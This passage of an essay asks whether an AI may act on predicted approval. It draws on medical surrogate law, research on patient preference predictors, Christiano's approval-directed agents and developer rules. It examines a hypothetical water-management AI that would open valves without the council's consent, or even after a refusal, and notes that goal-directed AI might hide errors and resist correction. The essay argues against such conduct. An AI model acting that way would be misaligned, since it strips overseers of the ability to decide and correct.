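New Jersey dealt with weak evidence of a patient's wishes differently in the 1985 case of Claire Conroy, an 84-year-old nursing-home resident, by requiring stronger evidence of suffering to make up for it. Doctors may stop treatment if the patient would clearly have refused it. If there is only some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, the burdens of her continued life must also markedly outweigh its satisfactions. If there is no trustworthy evidence, doctors may stop only if her suffering would make continuing treatment inhumane, and otherwise they should preserve her life.

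An AI could adopt something like this scale. An emptied reservoir stays empty until it rains, but the council can still empty a full one next month, though perhaps not in time for this plan. The AI should therefore need better evidence to empty the reservoir on a prediction than to leave it alone. The Cruzan case also shows that the evidence has to address the specific decision. The Supreme Court noted that Cruzan's remarks to her housemate didn't deal with withdrawing food and water. Similarly, the council's votes on pump contracts don't deal with lead.

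### Best interests in England, will and preferences at the UN

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires every decision on behalf of someone who lacks capacity to be made in that person's best interests. It doesn't define best interests, and its official notes give the wide range of decisions as the reason. Instead, it requires the decision-maker to consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, their past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. The decision-maker should also consult those who care for the person, where practicable. What the person would have chosen is therefore only one factor in the decision.

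The case of David James raised the question of how much weight a patient's likely wishes deserve. James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent months in critical care when his hospital asked the court to declare that doctors could withhold three painful treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family disagreed, because he had been determined to beat cancer and they believed he would feel the same way about this illness. According to a Hastings Center essay on the case, one judge assumed that he would want what a reasonable individual would want. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and said that the test should consider the actual patient's point of view.

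The court did not adopt substituted judgment, however. The starting point is still a strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's interests, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. Davidson (2014), in *Best interests*, reads the law as requiring attention to a patient's likely wishes but never letting them prevail. The court also stressed that it could do for James only what he could have done for himself. Patients cannot order a doctor to give a treatment, so a judge could not order one by predicting that James would have wanted it. The same should hold for the AI, which cannot gain the power to put more lead in the water than the law allows by predicting the approval of a council that lacks that power itself.

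Section 5 of the Act comes close to hypothetical consent. A carer who reasonably believes that a person lacks capacity, and that an act is in the person's best interests, has the same protection from liability as if the person had been able to consent and had done so. But the carer doesn't have to show that the person would have consented. Parliament created the permission and set conditions that concern the person's capacity and interests. The carer remains liable for negligence, and may restrain the person only to prevent harm to that person and only in proportion to that harm.

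The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to the whole approach. In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), it called on states to replace systems in which others decide for disabled adults with systems that support them in deciding for themselves. If considerable efforts don't reveal what someone wants, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on the person's best interests.

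This sounds like substituted judgment, but the Massachusetts court's version has us imagine a competent Saikewicz and ask what he would choose. The committee would have us interpret the actual man, including how he reacts when a nurse brings the needle. This avoids the puzzle about the imagined Saikewicz, but not every difficulty. A patient may pull out a drip in a panic after years of saying that he wants to live as long as possible, and someone then has to decide whether his panic or his earlier statements are the better guide to his will.

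Neither approach deals much with a principal who merely knows less than the agent. Under English law, others decide for someone who can't, based on what would be good for that person, while the committee wants the person to get more help in deciding. An AI that took the committee's view of the councillors would spend the afternoon explaining the plan to them.

### Treating first and asking later

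Emergencies leave no time for this. The House of Lords accepted in 1989 that doctors may lawfully give a patient who can't consent the treatment necessary in her best interests, and section 5 now covers most such cases in England and Wales. German law gives more prominence to the patient's will. Under section 630d of the German Civil Code, doctors need the patient's consent or, if she can't give it, the consent of someone authorized to act for her, unless her advance directive already permits or forbids the treatment. If the treatment can't be postponed and they can't get consent in time, they may go ahead provided it matches her presumed will.

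Sections 677 to 683 of the same code cover looking after other people's affairs without being asked, as Paul does when he deals with the burst pipe. He has to act as Ines's interests require, with regard to her actual or presumed will. If he meets this standard when he breaks the window to reach the stopcock, he can recover his expenses from her. Because he is averting an imminent danger, he is liable for damage only if he causes it deliberately or through gross negligence. But if stepping in at all goes against her will and he should have realised this, he must generally pay for the resulting damage even if he was careful.

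He also has to tell her as soon as he can, and wait for her decision unless waiting is dangerous. So he may turn off the water on Saturday, but if her phone is on again by Sunday, he can't order new floorboards just because he feels sure she would choose oak. His permission to act on her presumed will lasts only as long as the emergency and her absence.

The code does let him disregard her opposition in one kind of case, when she would otherwise fail to perform in time a duty that matters to the public or a legal duty to support someone. An AI's supplier might like this rule, since cities have duties to provide water. But the rule depends on what the principal owes others, not on what she would have approved. An AI that relied on a similar rule would have to show that the city was about to break a duty and that emptying the reservoir would prevent the breach.

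### The patient who would have agreed anyway

A different rule, in section 630h(2), applies to patients who could have been asked. Suppose a surgeon operates on a woman's spine without telling her that the operation sometimes damages a nerve. The damage occurs and she sues. Her consent was defective because she didn't know the risk, but the surgeon may argue that she would have agreed even if he had told her about it. German courts have not let doctors win this argument just by showing that a reasonable patient would have agreed. If she can make it plausible that knowing the risk would have left her in a real dilemma, she doesn't have to prove that she would have refused.

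Lawyers call this defence hypothetical consent, and it is the closest thing in these rules to Premise 2. The patient is capable, nobody asked her the right question, and her imagined answer makes a difference. But the defence applies only after the operation, when a court is deciding who pays. To decide compensation, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the surgeon had done his duty, so her hypothetical answer matters in the same way as the speed at which a careful driver would have taken a bend. The surgeon must still inform her, and he can't leave out the nerve damage just because he expects to win the argument later.

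Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also applied this reasoning in criminal law, where it is much more controversial. In a 2003 case, a surgeon operated on the wrong disc in a patient's back. Her doctors hid the mistake by telling her that the slipped disc had come back, and she agreed to a second operation. The court held that this operation would be lawful if she would have agreed to it had she known the truth, and that any doubt about this should count in favour of the accused.

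Critics object that a patient's right to decide is worth little if a doctor can lie to her and escape punishment unless the prosecution proves that she would have refused. Defenders such as the criminal lawyer Lothar Kuhlen argue that the law should hold a doctor responsible for a harm only if his failure to inform the patient made a difference to it. The critics seem to be right. How much the patient has lost depends greatly on whether the lie changed the outcome, but a doctor who lies to get a signature has taken a decision away from her even if she would have made it the same way. This is Enoch's complaint that the power to consent was hers and she did not get to use it.

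If the AI opens the valves without asking and the council later sues its supplier, the supplier might argue that an informed council would have said yes. This might reduce the damages, but it would not show that the AI was allowed to open the valves.

### The conditions, applied to the council

The law usually lets someone act on another person's presumed will only when five conditions hold: the person can't be asked, the decision can't wait, no refusal is known, there is some evidence of what the person valued, and whoever decides is accountable for the decision. Courts sometimes allow it when one condition is missing, as in the case of Saikewicz, who had left no evidence of earlier values. The hypothetical-consent defence meets fewer of these conditions, which is one reason to treat it as a defence and not as a permission.

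The councillors can be asked. The English Act presumes that an adult has capacity, and it requires others to take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to. He counts as able to understand if he can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. He doesn't lose capacity by deciding unwisely. Most importantly, the inability has to come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and a lack of training in hydraulics is neither. He needs to understand, among other things, the reasonably foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no and not deciding. The AI can probably fit most of those on a page, even if it can't explain the valve movements.

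Whether the decision can wait is harder to settle, because the plan can't start after six. But a deadline is only an emergency if something serious happens when it passes. Leonard will die if his doctors miss theirs, while the city might face some weeks of water restrictions. It also matters why the AI is short of time. A surgeon who sees on Monday that an operation may have to go further than the patient has agreed to should raise it with her before the anaesthetic, and can't use the fact that she is unconscious on Thursday as an excuse for not asking. If the AI had a draft of the plan a week ago, it has used up the time in which the council could have learned enough to judge it.

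Even in a real emergency, the permission covers only what can't wait. The English Act requires people to consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way less restrictive of the person. If the AI couldn't reach anyone and water pressure was about to fail at the hospital, it might be justified in moving water there from a neighbouring district for the night. The emergency wouldn't justify nine days of changes, or anything that could wait until the councillors were back.

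The original argument goes furthest beyond these rules when it allows the AI to act "even after a refusal". The English Act lets doctors keep someone alive against the decision of an attorney he appointed, but only while a court considers the dispute. It has no similar exception for a capable patient's own refusal. An AI also has to look for refusals before it relies on their absence. The council may have closed the idle main for a reason recorded in a 1998 file, which a model trained on ten years of votes would miss.

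The AI does better on evidence of earlier values. It has far more than the New Jersey court had about Karen Quinlan, and it may know the councillors' record better than they do, which can make its prediction more accurate. But the permission depends on several conditions, and meeting one of them very well isn't enough. If a patient is awake, her doctor still has to ask her, even if he has read every letter she ever wrote.

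Accountability is the remaining condition. In the cases above, a judge could question the guardian, a committee could review the prognosis, and a careless carer could face a claim for damages. Although nobody can sue an AI, the law could make its supplier or the city liable for what it does, and no doubt should. But holding someone to account involves judging whether they decided well. A second doctor can read Leonard's chart in ten minutes and say whether the first was right about the ventilator, while the council's engineers would need weeks to check the water plan. Any judgment of the AI's decision would therefore come long after the water had gone.

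### When incomprehension is total

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the water plan is too easy an example. Another plan's consequences might depend on so many interactions that no human could follow them, however long the AI explained. Councillors who voted for that plan would know no more about what they were agreeing to than an unconscious man would. English law itself tests capacity by whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, and nobody could understand the information about this plan. Requiring that the inability come from a disorder of the brain then looks arbitrary, since a person with a healthy brain may be as unable to understand this plan as Saikewicz was to understand chemotherapy. Asking for a vote might even be worse than useless, because the AI could use the approval of people who did not understand the plan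 to avoid responsibility for it.

This is a serious argument, and it seems right that a signature nobody could give with understanding shouldn't protect the AI. But it doesn't follow that the AI may act without one. An unconscious man can't have any view about what is happening to him, while the councillors know they can't understand the plan and can decide what to do about that. They might refuse to put drinking water through anything nobody can explain to them, ask for a simpler plan that saves less water, or tell the AI to use its judgment within limits they set. Each of these is a decision about their own affairs that they can understand, and people make similar ones when they hire an accountant or turn down a surgeon.

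There is also a reason to require an impairment. Without that requirement, anyone who knew enough more than you about a subject could treat you as incapable of deciding about it. Your accountant, for example, could take over your tax decisions. The law instead lets you decide even if you know little about the subject, and an expert who disagrees has to persuade you.

Suppose, though, that someone must decide for the council because its members are as helpless as Saikewicz was. In his case the superintendent of the state school went to court, a court-appointed guardian reported on his interests, two doctors gave evidence and a judge decided. None of them could act alone on a confident prediction of what he would have wanted. The AI proposes to devise the plan, predict the council's approval and open the valves itself. Emergency doctors come close to combining these roles, but they use treatments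 that other doctors understand, and only while the patient is unconscious. The councillors will be no better able to understand the plan tomorrow, so a permission based on their failure to understand it would have no natural end.

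## Predicting what a patient would choose

Leonard's daughter may have legal standing to decide for him, but she still has to work out what he would choose. She has known him all her life and remembers what he said after visiting his brother in intensive care. Researchers have tested how accurately people with this kind of knowledge predict a patient's choices. Their results bear on Premise 3 because an AI that predicts approval has the same task.

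Nobody can find out what a patient wants while incapacitated, which would be the best standard for testing a surrogate's decision. In most studies, researchers instead describe a hypothetical illness to someone who still has capacity, ask which treatments he would want, and separately ask his surrogate to guess his answers. In one study, researchers asked patients to imagine that a major stroke had left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months they were unlikely to wake up. The researchers then asked whether the patients would have told the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

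In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues published a systematic review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Together, the studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

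Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have chosen, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), guided exercises to help surrogates clarify the patient's values haven't improved their accuracy either. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

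Accuracy of 68 per cent on yes-or-no questions is better than chance, but that does not by itself show knowledge of the patient, because guessing the most common answer can also beat chance. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who guessed "no" for all of them would be right about three-quarters of them without having met any, but wrong about everyone who wanted to be kept alive.

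An accuracy figure also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If Leonard's daughter wrongly predicts that he would accept the ventilator, he may get some weeks of treatment he didn't want, but if she wrongly predicts that he would refuse it, he will probably die. In the Cruzan case, the Supreme Court let Missouri guard much more strictly against the second mistake.

### From similar patients to one patient

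In a 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues tried to predict patients' choices from what most people want. Their rule took no account of who the patient was. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so in those the rule was based on whether the prognosis sounded good or bad. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with family surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. The surrogates probably did better than their usual 68 per cent because many of the harder scenarios were unsuitable for the comparison.

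A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for one in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, large surveys would record people's values, relevant experiences and details such as age, religion and education, as well as what they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. A doctor could then enter Leonard's details and get the probability that he would want the ventilator. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They argued that if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over fifty would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

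The newer proposal is to build a predictor for one person. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest fine-tuning a large language model, which means giving an already trained model further training on a smaller collection of data. The data would come from the patient and could include emails, blog posts, medical records, answers to questionnaires, and perhaps choices made in a phone game in the waiting room. Developers could give the medical answers more weight than the shopping history by repeating them more often during training.

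Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no treatment instructions, and her relatives disagree about what she would have chosen. A predictor based on data from similar people might indicate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding. A predictor trained on her own writing might instead predict that she would want it to continue. This second predictor would also estimate how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

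According to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), nobody had adopted a predictor in ordinary clinical practice eighteen years after the idea was first proposed.

### The first tests

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor that uses machine learning. Its developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the personalised predictor. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey and tried to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more about what the person valued. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, on people whose answers the researchers had not used in training.

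That figure is barely above the surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy in the 2006 review, but the review covered different questions and different people. The comparison with partners is better evidence because the models and the partners predicted the same answers.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was only 53 per cent after five answers and 64 per cent after ten, and further examples added little. It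 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously.

The AI in the water plan has far more than 28 votes to learn from, but if its learning levels off in the same way, another hundred votes on pump contracts may not help it much. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same researchers describe GPT-4's figure of about 70 per cent as a result for average choices, from data in which preferences were homogeneous. They say it is unclear whether language models can predict the choices of individuals who want different things, which a personalised predictor would have to do for S.

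The highest figure comes from the smallest study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people in Singapore, all aged forty or over, trained an agent built on GPT-4o to speak for them. They told it what they valued, then worked through five scenarios about CPR, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. For each, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and then said whether the recommendation matched what they would want. They said it did in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent).

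In nine of those 65 cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It had therefore correctly predicted 56 of the 75 choices, or 74.7 per cent. Of its 19 mistakes, 13 were recommendations to resuscitate someone who had said no, and six were recommendations not to resuscitate someone who had said yes. A crude rule like that of Shalowitz and colleagues, with CPR given in the two scenarios with a better prognosis and withheld in the other three, would have matched 53 choices. With only 15 participants, the agent's lead of three choices is very weak evidence that it predicts better than the rule.

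The participants who changed their answers to agree with the agent may have thought of something new, and their second answers may have been better for it. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's detailed reasoning helped people reflect. If so, the 86.7 per cent reflects both how well the agent predicted people's choices and how far it persuaded them. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project to build such a predictor, cites the figure without mentioning that participants had read the agent's advice before they agreed with it.

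More accurate systems may well come. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite a language model personalised from interviews that scored about 85 per cent in predicting people's attitudes and values. They give this figure relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. They expect that such success could carry over to medical choices, but agree that only experiments can show whether it does.

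### Whose reasons are they?

Many critics would object to a predictor even if it were accurate. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI-based predictors and found more arguments against the predictors than for them. One of the main complaints is that a prediction from group statistics ignores the patient's own reasons. Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin both argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than an accurate prediction from such statistics. Earp and colleagues summarise the strongest version of this view as the claim that a decision made for someone should draw only on the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have.

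Suppose Leonard dreads ventilators because of what he saw happen to his brother. A predictor is used to estimate his choice, and it correctly predicts that he would refuse one, based on his being a retired man of 71 with a degree. Leonard would never have given his degree as a reason to refuse life support.

One reply is that evidence about what someone would choose doesn't have to be his reason for choosing it. Leonard's daughter may infer that he would refuse the ventilator from how tightly he held her hand outside his brother's room. His grip isn't a reason to refuse a ventilator either, but it would be strange to forbid her to rely on it. The strong version of the objection would rule out much of what loving relatives do. A weaker version, which requires only that the evidence reflect something he cared about, is more plausible. It would allow predictions based on his grip but not on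 his degree.

The personalised predictor is meant to satisfy this weaker demand. In their reply, Earp and colleagues imagine one that points to a 1990 email in which the patient described how a stroke had left a friend's father unable to communicate, and said he would not want to live on in that condition. His family and doctors could then decide how much weight to give the email. Starke and Jox worry that the model might instead fall back on the most common view in its original training data, and so attribute that view to a patient who held the opposite one. They also think respect for a patient requires understanding his personal reasoning. Earp and colleagues treat the first worry as a technical matter for testing. They answer the second by arguing that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why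 he draws the line there.

They seem right that knowing his answer is useful even without knowing his reasons. But a language model can usually produce a plausible reason for either answer, so the family should give more weight to the email than to the model's interpretation of it.

The recent paper *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if there is relevant evidence about the individual patient, and unhelpful otherwise. This isn't quite right, because the evidence may exist without anyone knowing about it. Nobody can read thirty years of Leonard's emails in an evening, for example. But once the system has found the right email, his daughter can read it herself, so the system has helped her by searching the emails rather than by predicting his choice.

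### Patients who would rather not be predicted

Jakob Mainz raises a different objection, that people care about how others make decisions for them as well as which treatment they get. A survey that Refolo and colleagues discuss asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor involved if a car accident left them unable to decide; 78.9 per cent said yes and 15.2 per cent said no. If this survey is a fair guide, a hospital that used a predictor for every incapacitated patient would go against the wishes of roughly one in seven.

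Earp and colleagues would have the personalised predictor estimate these preferences as well. That may catch some of the people who would object, but it relies on the disputed method to decide whether that method should be used. The computer would have to go through Leonard's emails to find out that he would hate it doing so. Asking people in advance would be simpler. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in their advance directives whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to settle treatment decisions, which would be a standing permission.

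Another objection is that a correct guess is still not the patient's choice. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog argues that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than delivering the right treatment. Its author thinks predictors could instead be justified because they might honour a patient's identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden. Honouring a patient's identity is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation.

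Defenders of predictors can reply that Leonard is unconscious, so nobody is taking a choice away from him. If the doctors don't use the algorithm's guess, they will use his daughter's, which isn't his choice either. This reply is probably enough for patients like Leonard, but it works only for people who can't choose for themselves, and the councillors can.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, each of whom had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor of patients' choices if it made surrogates more accurate. One of them quoted the saying that two heads are better than one, and another liked starting with a road map instead of a blank sheet of paper. The other five had no use for a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

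Surrogates might want help because these decisions can be distressing. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which a third of those deciding for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Yet the interviewees generally wanted surrogates to control how the decision was made, including whether to consult a predictor. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. In the interviewees' view, the predictor informs someone who already has the authority to decide, much as the AI's forecasts might inform the council before it votes.

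### What the percentages measure

All these accuracy figures for medical choices compare a prediction with a person's answer to a question they could understand. Most people know roughly what a ventilator does, and the participants in Singapore watched a video on planning care and read an information sheet on CPR before they chose.

Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can directly check a prediction about a patient who has lost capacity. He may have left no record of what he thought, and he may die without regaining the ability to answer. If he recovers, his answer may differ from the one he would have given before, because serious illness can change a person. They conclude that hypothetical scenarios are the best test available. Where possible, they would also study people close to losing capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what these patients say shortly before losing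 it and after any recovery.

They also think it unreasonable to demand certainty from a predictor when no surrogate can offer it. This is plainly right for Leonard, because someone has to decide about the ventilator tonight, and a guess that is right 70 per cent of the time is better than one that is right 60 per cent. The council's case is different because it has options other than guessing.

Hypothetical answers can also be unreliable because people often can't tell how they will feel about an illness until they have it. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that using people's forecasts to train or score a model therefore risks being circular. A model with a perfect score might only have learned to repeat Leonard's mistakes about himself. They describe a possible remedy, a "digital life model" that would adjust a person's expectations using evidence of how similar people expected to respond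 to a situation and how they actually did. That evidence has to come from people who have been in such a situation and can talk about it.

Preferences can change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time and through changes in their health. But the paper puts the share whose preferences changed unpredictably at about 30 per cent. A predictor that reproduced last year's answers perfectly could still be wrong about many of these patients today.

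In a single session of five scenarios, nine of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences. After reading about a long decline that ends in a nursing home, one woman lowered both the pain and the cost she would accept for a longer life from five out of ten to one. The scenario may have made her think about something she hadn't considered. Premise 3 concerns what people would say once they understood, so if understanding changes their answers, the answers they gave beforehand are a poor standard for judging the prediction.

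Accuracy also seems to drop when the question is less familiar. The surrogates did better on the scenarios that suited the crude rule, which mostly involved well-known things like coma and CPR, than overall. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a study in which surrogates predicted whether the patient would want to take part in research, and they were right only a little over half the time. A plan the councillors can't follow is even less familiar to them, so predictions of whether they would approve it may be less accurate too.

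### When there is no answer to compare

Researchers could easily have tested a predictor on Leonard before his stroke. They could have described the pneumonia and the ventilator to him, given him time to think, and compared his answer with the predictor's. This test is harder with the water plan because the councillors can't think it through well enough to give an informed answer by six.

The city might later be able to test the AI's predictions instead of relying on the AI's own claims about its accuracy. The engineers could take some weeks to check the plan and teach the councillors enough to judge it, and the city could then compare their votes with what the AI had predicted on the first day. It could do the same with old plans and rejected ones. If the AI predicted well across several dozen plans, that would be real evidence for Premise 3 and would help the council decide how far to trust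 the AI's predictions in an emergency. The evidence would have limits, since each councillor would have learned the facts in one particular order, and Ruth might have voted differently if she had visited the east side first.

This test cannot be run on a plan that no human could ever understand, because there will never be an informed vote to compare with the prediction. The argument depends on Premise 3 most for plans of this kind.

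As a substitute, the city might give the councillors a summary of the plan and check whether the AI had predicted their reaction. But that would test how well the AI predicts reactions to its own summary. If the councillors heard its recommendation before they answered, their agreement would be even weaker evidence. In nearly half the cases where the agent in Singapore had guessed wrong, the participant sided with it after reading its reasons. A more persuasive AI could therefore appear more accurate without predicting any better.

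Alternatively, the city could carry out the plan and ask the councillors afterwards whether they were glad. Suppose the taps run clear all summer and the councillors are delighted. This shows how they feel about the outcome they got, but the plan risked other outcomes too. Ruth might be relieved that the plan worked and still insist that she would never have agreed to it. The city also wouldn't learn how the councillors would have felt about the plan it didn't follow.

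The AI's supplier could give a better answer by arguing that the city can test the prediction in parts. The city can check the AI's model of what the councillors care about against choices they do understand, and its hydraulics against what happens in the pipes. If both are reliable, the supplier could say, the AI can combine them to predict what the councillors would say about a plan that is too complicated for them.

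This is persuasive if the plan's consequences are things the councillors already know how to weigh, such as the risk of lead in the water and the number of hours without water. But then the AI can tell them the risk and the number of hours, and they can vote. They don't need to follow the valve movements any more than Leonard needs to know how a ventilator regulates pressure, so Premise 1 is false of them. If the consequences are unfamiliar, the AI has to predict how the councillors would weigh something they have never weighed before. Neither their past choices nor a perfect record on water pressure tests that prediction.

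The AI may still be right about such plans, perhaps every time. It might report that it is 97 per cent sure the council would approve. People can check a weather forecaster's 97 per cent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days she gave that figure. The council has no comparable way to check the AI's 97 per cent, because it has never given an informed answer about these plans.

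## AI agents that act on predicted approval

An agent that manages someone's email or writes their code may take hundreds of small steps in a day, and its user doesn't want to approve each one. So some developers have software predict whether the user would approve. But these systems don't all predict the same thing. One might predict what the user would conclude after an afternoon's thought, and another which button the user would press when tired at the end of a long day.

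### Hugh and Arthur

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI could choose all its actions by predicting approval. In his Arbital essay *Approval directed agents*, a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, states the idea more formally. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), where V(*a*) is how good the operator would judge *a* to be on reflection. A precise version would have to define both "the operator" and "on reflection".

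Arthur doesn't ask Hugh for ratings, so Hugh can oversee many such agents with little effort. The imagined Hugh can also do things the real one has no time for, such as spending hours on a single decision or calling in assistants.

The usual alternative is to give an AI a goal and let it find the best way to reach that goal. Christiano worries that if the designers get the goal slightly wrong, the AI will have a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. If Arthur's picture of Hugh is slightly wrong, Arthur would probably just do poor work. For example, if the imagined Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant, and the real Hugh will soon notice. Arthur will also accept changes to its design as long as Hugh would approve of them.

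If the AI in the water plan worked this way, it would estimate how the councillors would rate each possible step after a few hours' thought, rather than look for the plan that leaves the most water in the reservoirs. If they would rate "ring the chief engineer" above "open the idle main", it would ring the engineer. Christiano thinks that even a fairly weak system could learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them.

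The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, though. In one of his examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It expects the imagined Hugh to know whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for a detour, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.999 compared with 0.99. An AI that acts whenever approval is likely enough makes the same mistake as Arthur does with the first set of ratings. It may be 99 per cent sure that the council would approve of using the idle main, but it also has to consider how much the council would mind if the main turned out to be contaminated.

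One objection to the proposal is that Arthur can't do better than Hugh can appreciate. If it plays chess, it will make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hopes to avoid this by imagining Hugh with more time and better helpers, perhaps including an earlier version of Arthur. He recognises that this brings back the difficulties with idealisation. Someone who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano would therefore rather predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This is a much smaller idealisation than the one in Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

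Hugh would still make mistakes after a few hours, and an agent that searches through enough actions for the highest rating may find one that he would rate highly only because he doesn't understand it. Christiano answers that Arthur should choose its own reasoning steps by the same test, so that it would look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings only if Hugh would approve of that. But Christiano isn't sure that anyone can build an intelligent agent like this without giving it internal goals, and he calls this probably the most important question for further research.

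Christiano also reports, in a comment on Arbital, that Yudkowsky objects to his optimism about robustness because of how a system trained to predict a human would generalise. This could matter for the water plan. Ten years of votes might fit the theory that the councillors approve what is good for the city just as well as the theory that they approve whatever the officials recommend. The AI can't tell which theory is right until the officials recommend something bad.

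Even if all this worked, predicted approval would only guide how Arthur used the authority Hugh had given it. Christiano thinks that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows what he wants.

### Rules that developers write down

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude has to stop if it expects them to say no, but the rule doesn't authorize it to act on an expected yes. Enoch's cases of unconscious patients suggested a similar asymmetry.

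The September 2025 version of OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, says that agents working alone for long periods should keep within a scope their principals have confirmed, explicitly or implicitly. The scope covers matters such as which side effects are acceptable and when the agent has to stop for approval. The word "implicitly" leaves some room for prediction, but the agent would be predicting how far an existing permission extends.

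Agents that did only what someone had spelled out would be of little use. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, therefore gives agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). Suppose you ask someone to send a document overnight, to arrive by ten, for no more than $100. The postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, your agent may reasonably choose the courier without asking you. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

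In this example, the agent may act on a prediction about what you want, within a task you have already given him. But Riedl and Desai point out that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving, and software agents do not. Software therefore lacks one of the main reasons people have to avoid interpreting their authority too broadly.

### Predicting what people will share

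*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a system that predicts whether a user would let an AI agent share a piece of data. The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by telling it which data it could share for particular tasks. For each item, such as a passport number or a taste in films, participants could answer "always", "never", "yes, but ask me next time" or "no, but ask me next time". The system then used some of a person's answers, along with those of people with similar habits, to predict the rest, and was right 85.1 per cent of the time.

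The researchers scored the system on 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were permissions and 2,319 were refusals. Always predicting yes would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. The system beat this by about 16 points when it had the user's past answers, but without them its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than always predicting yes. Even with those answers, it predicted yes for 15.2 per cent of the refusals, about 350 cases in which it would have shared something the person had said never to share.

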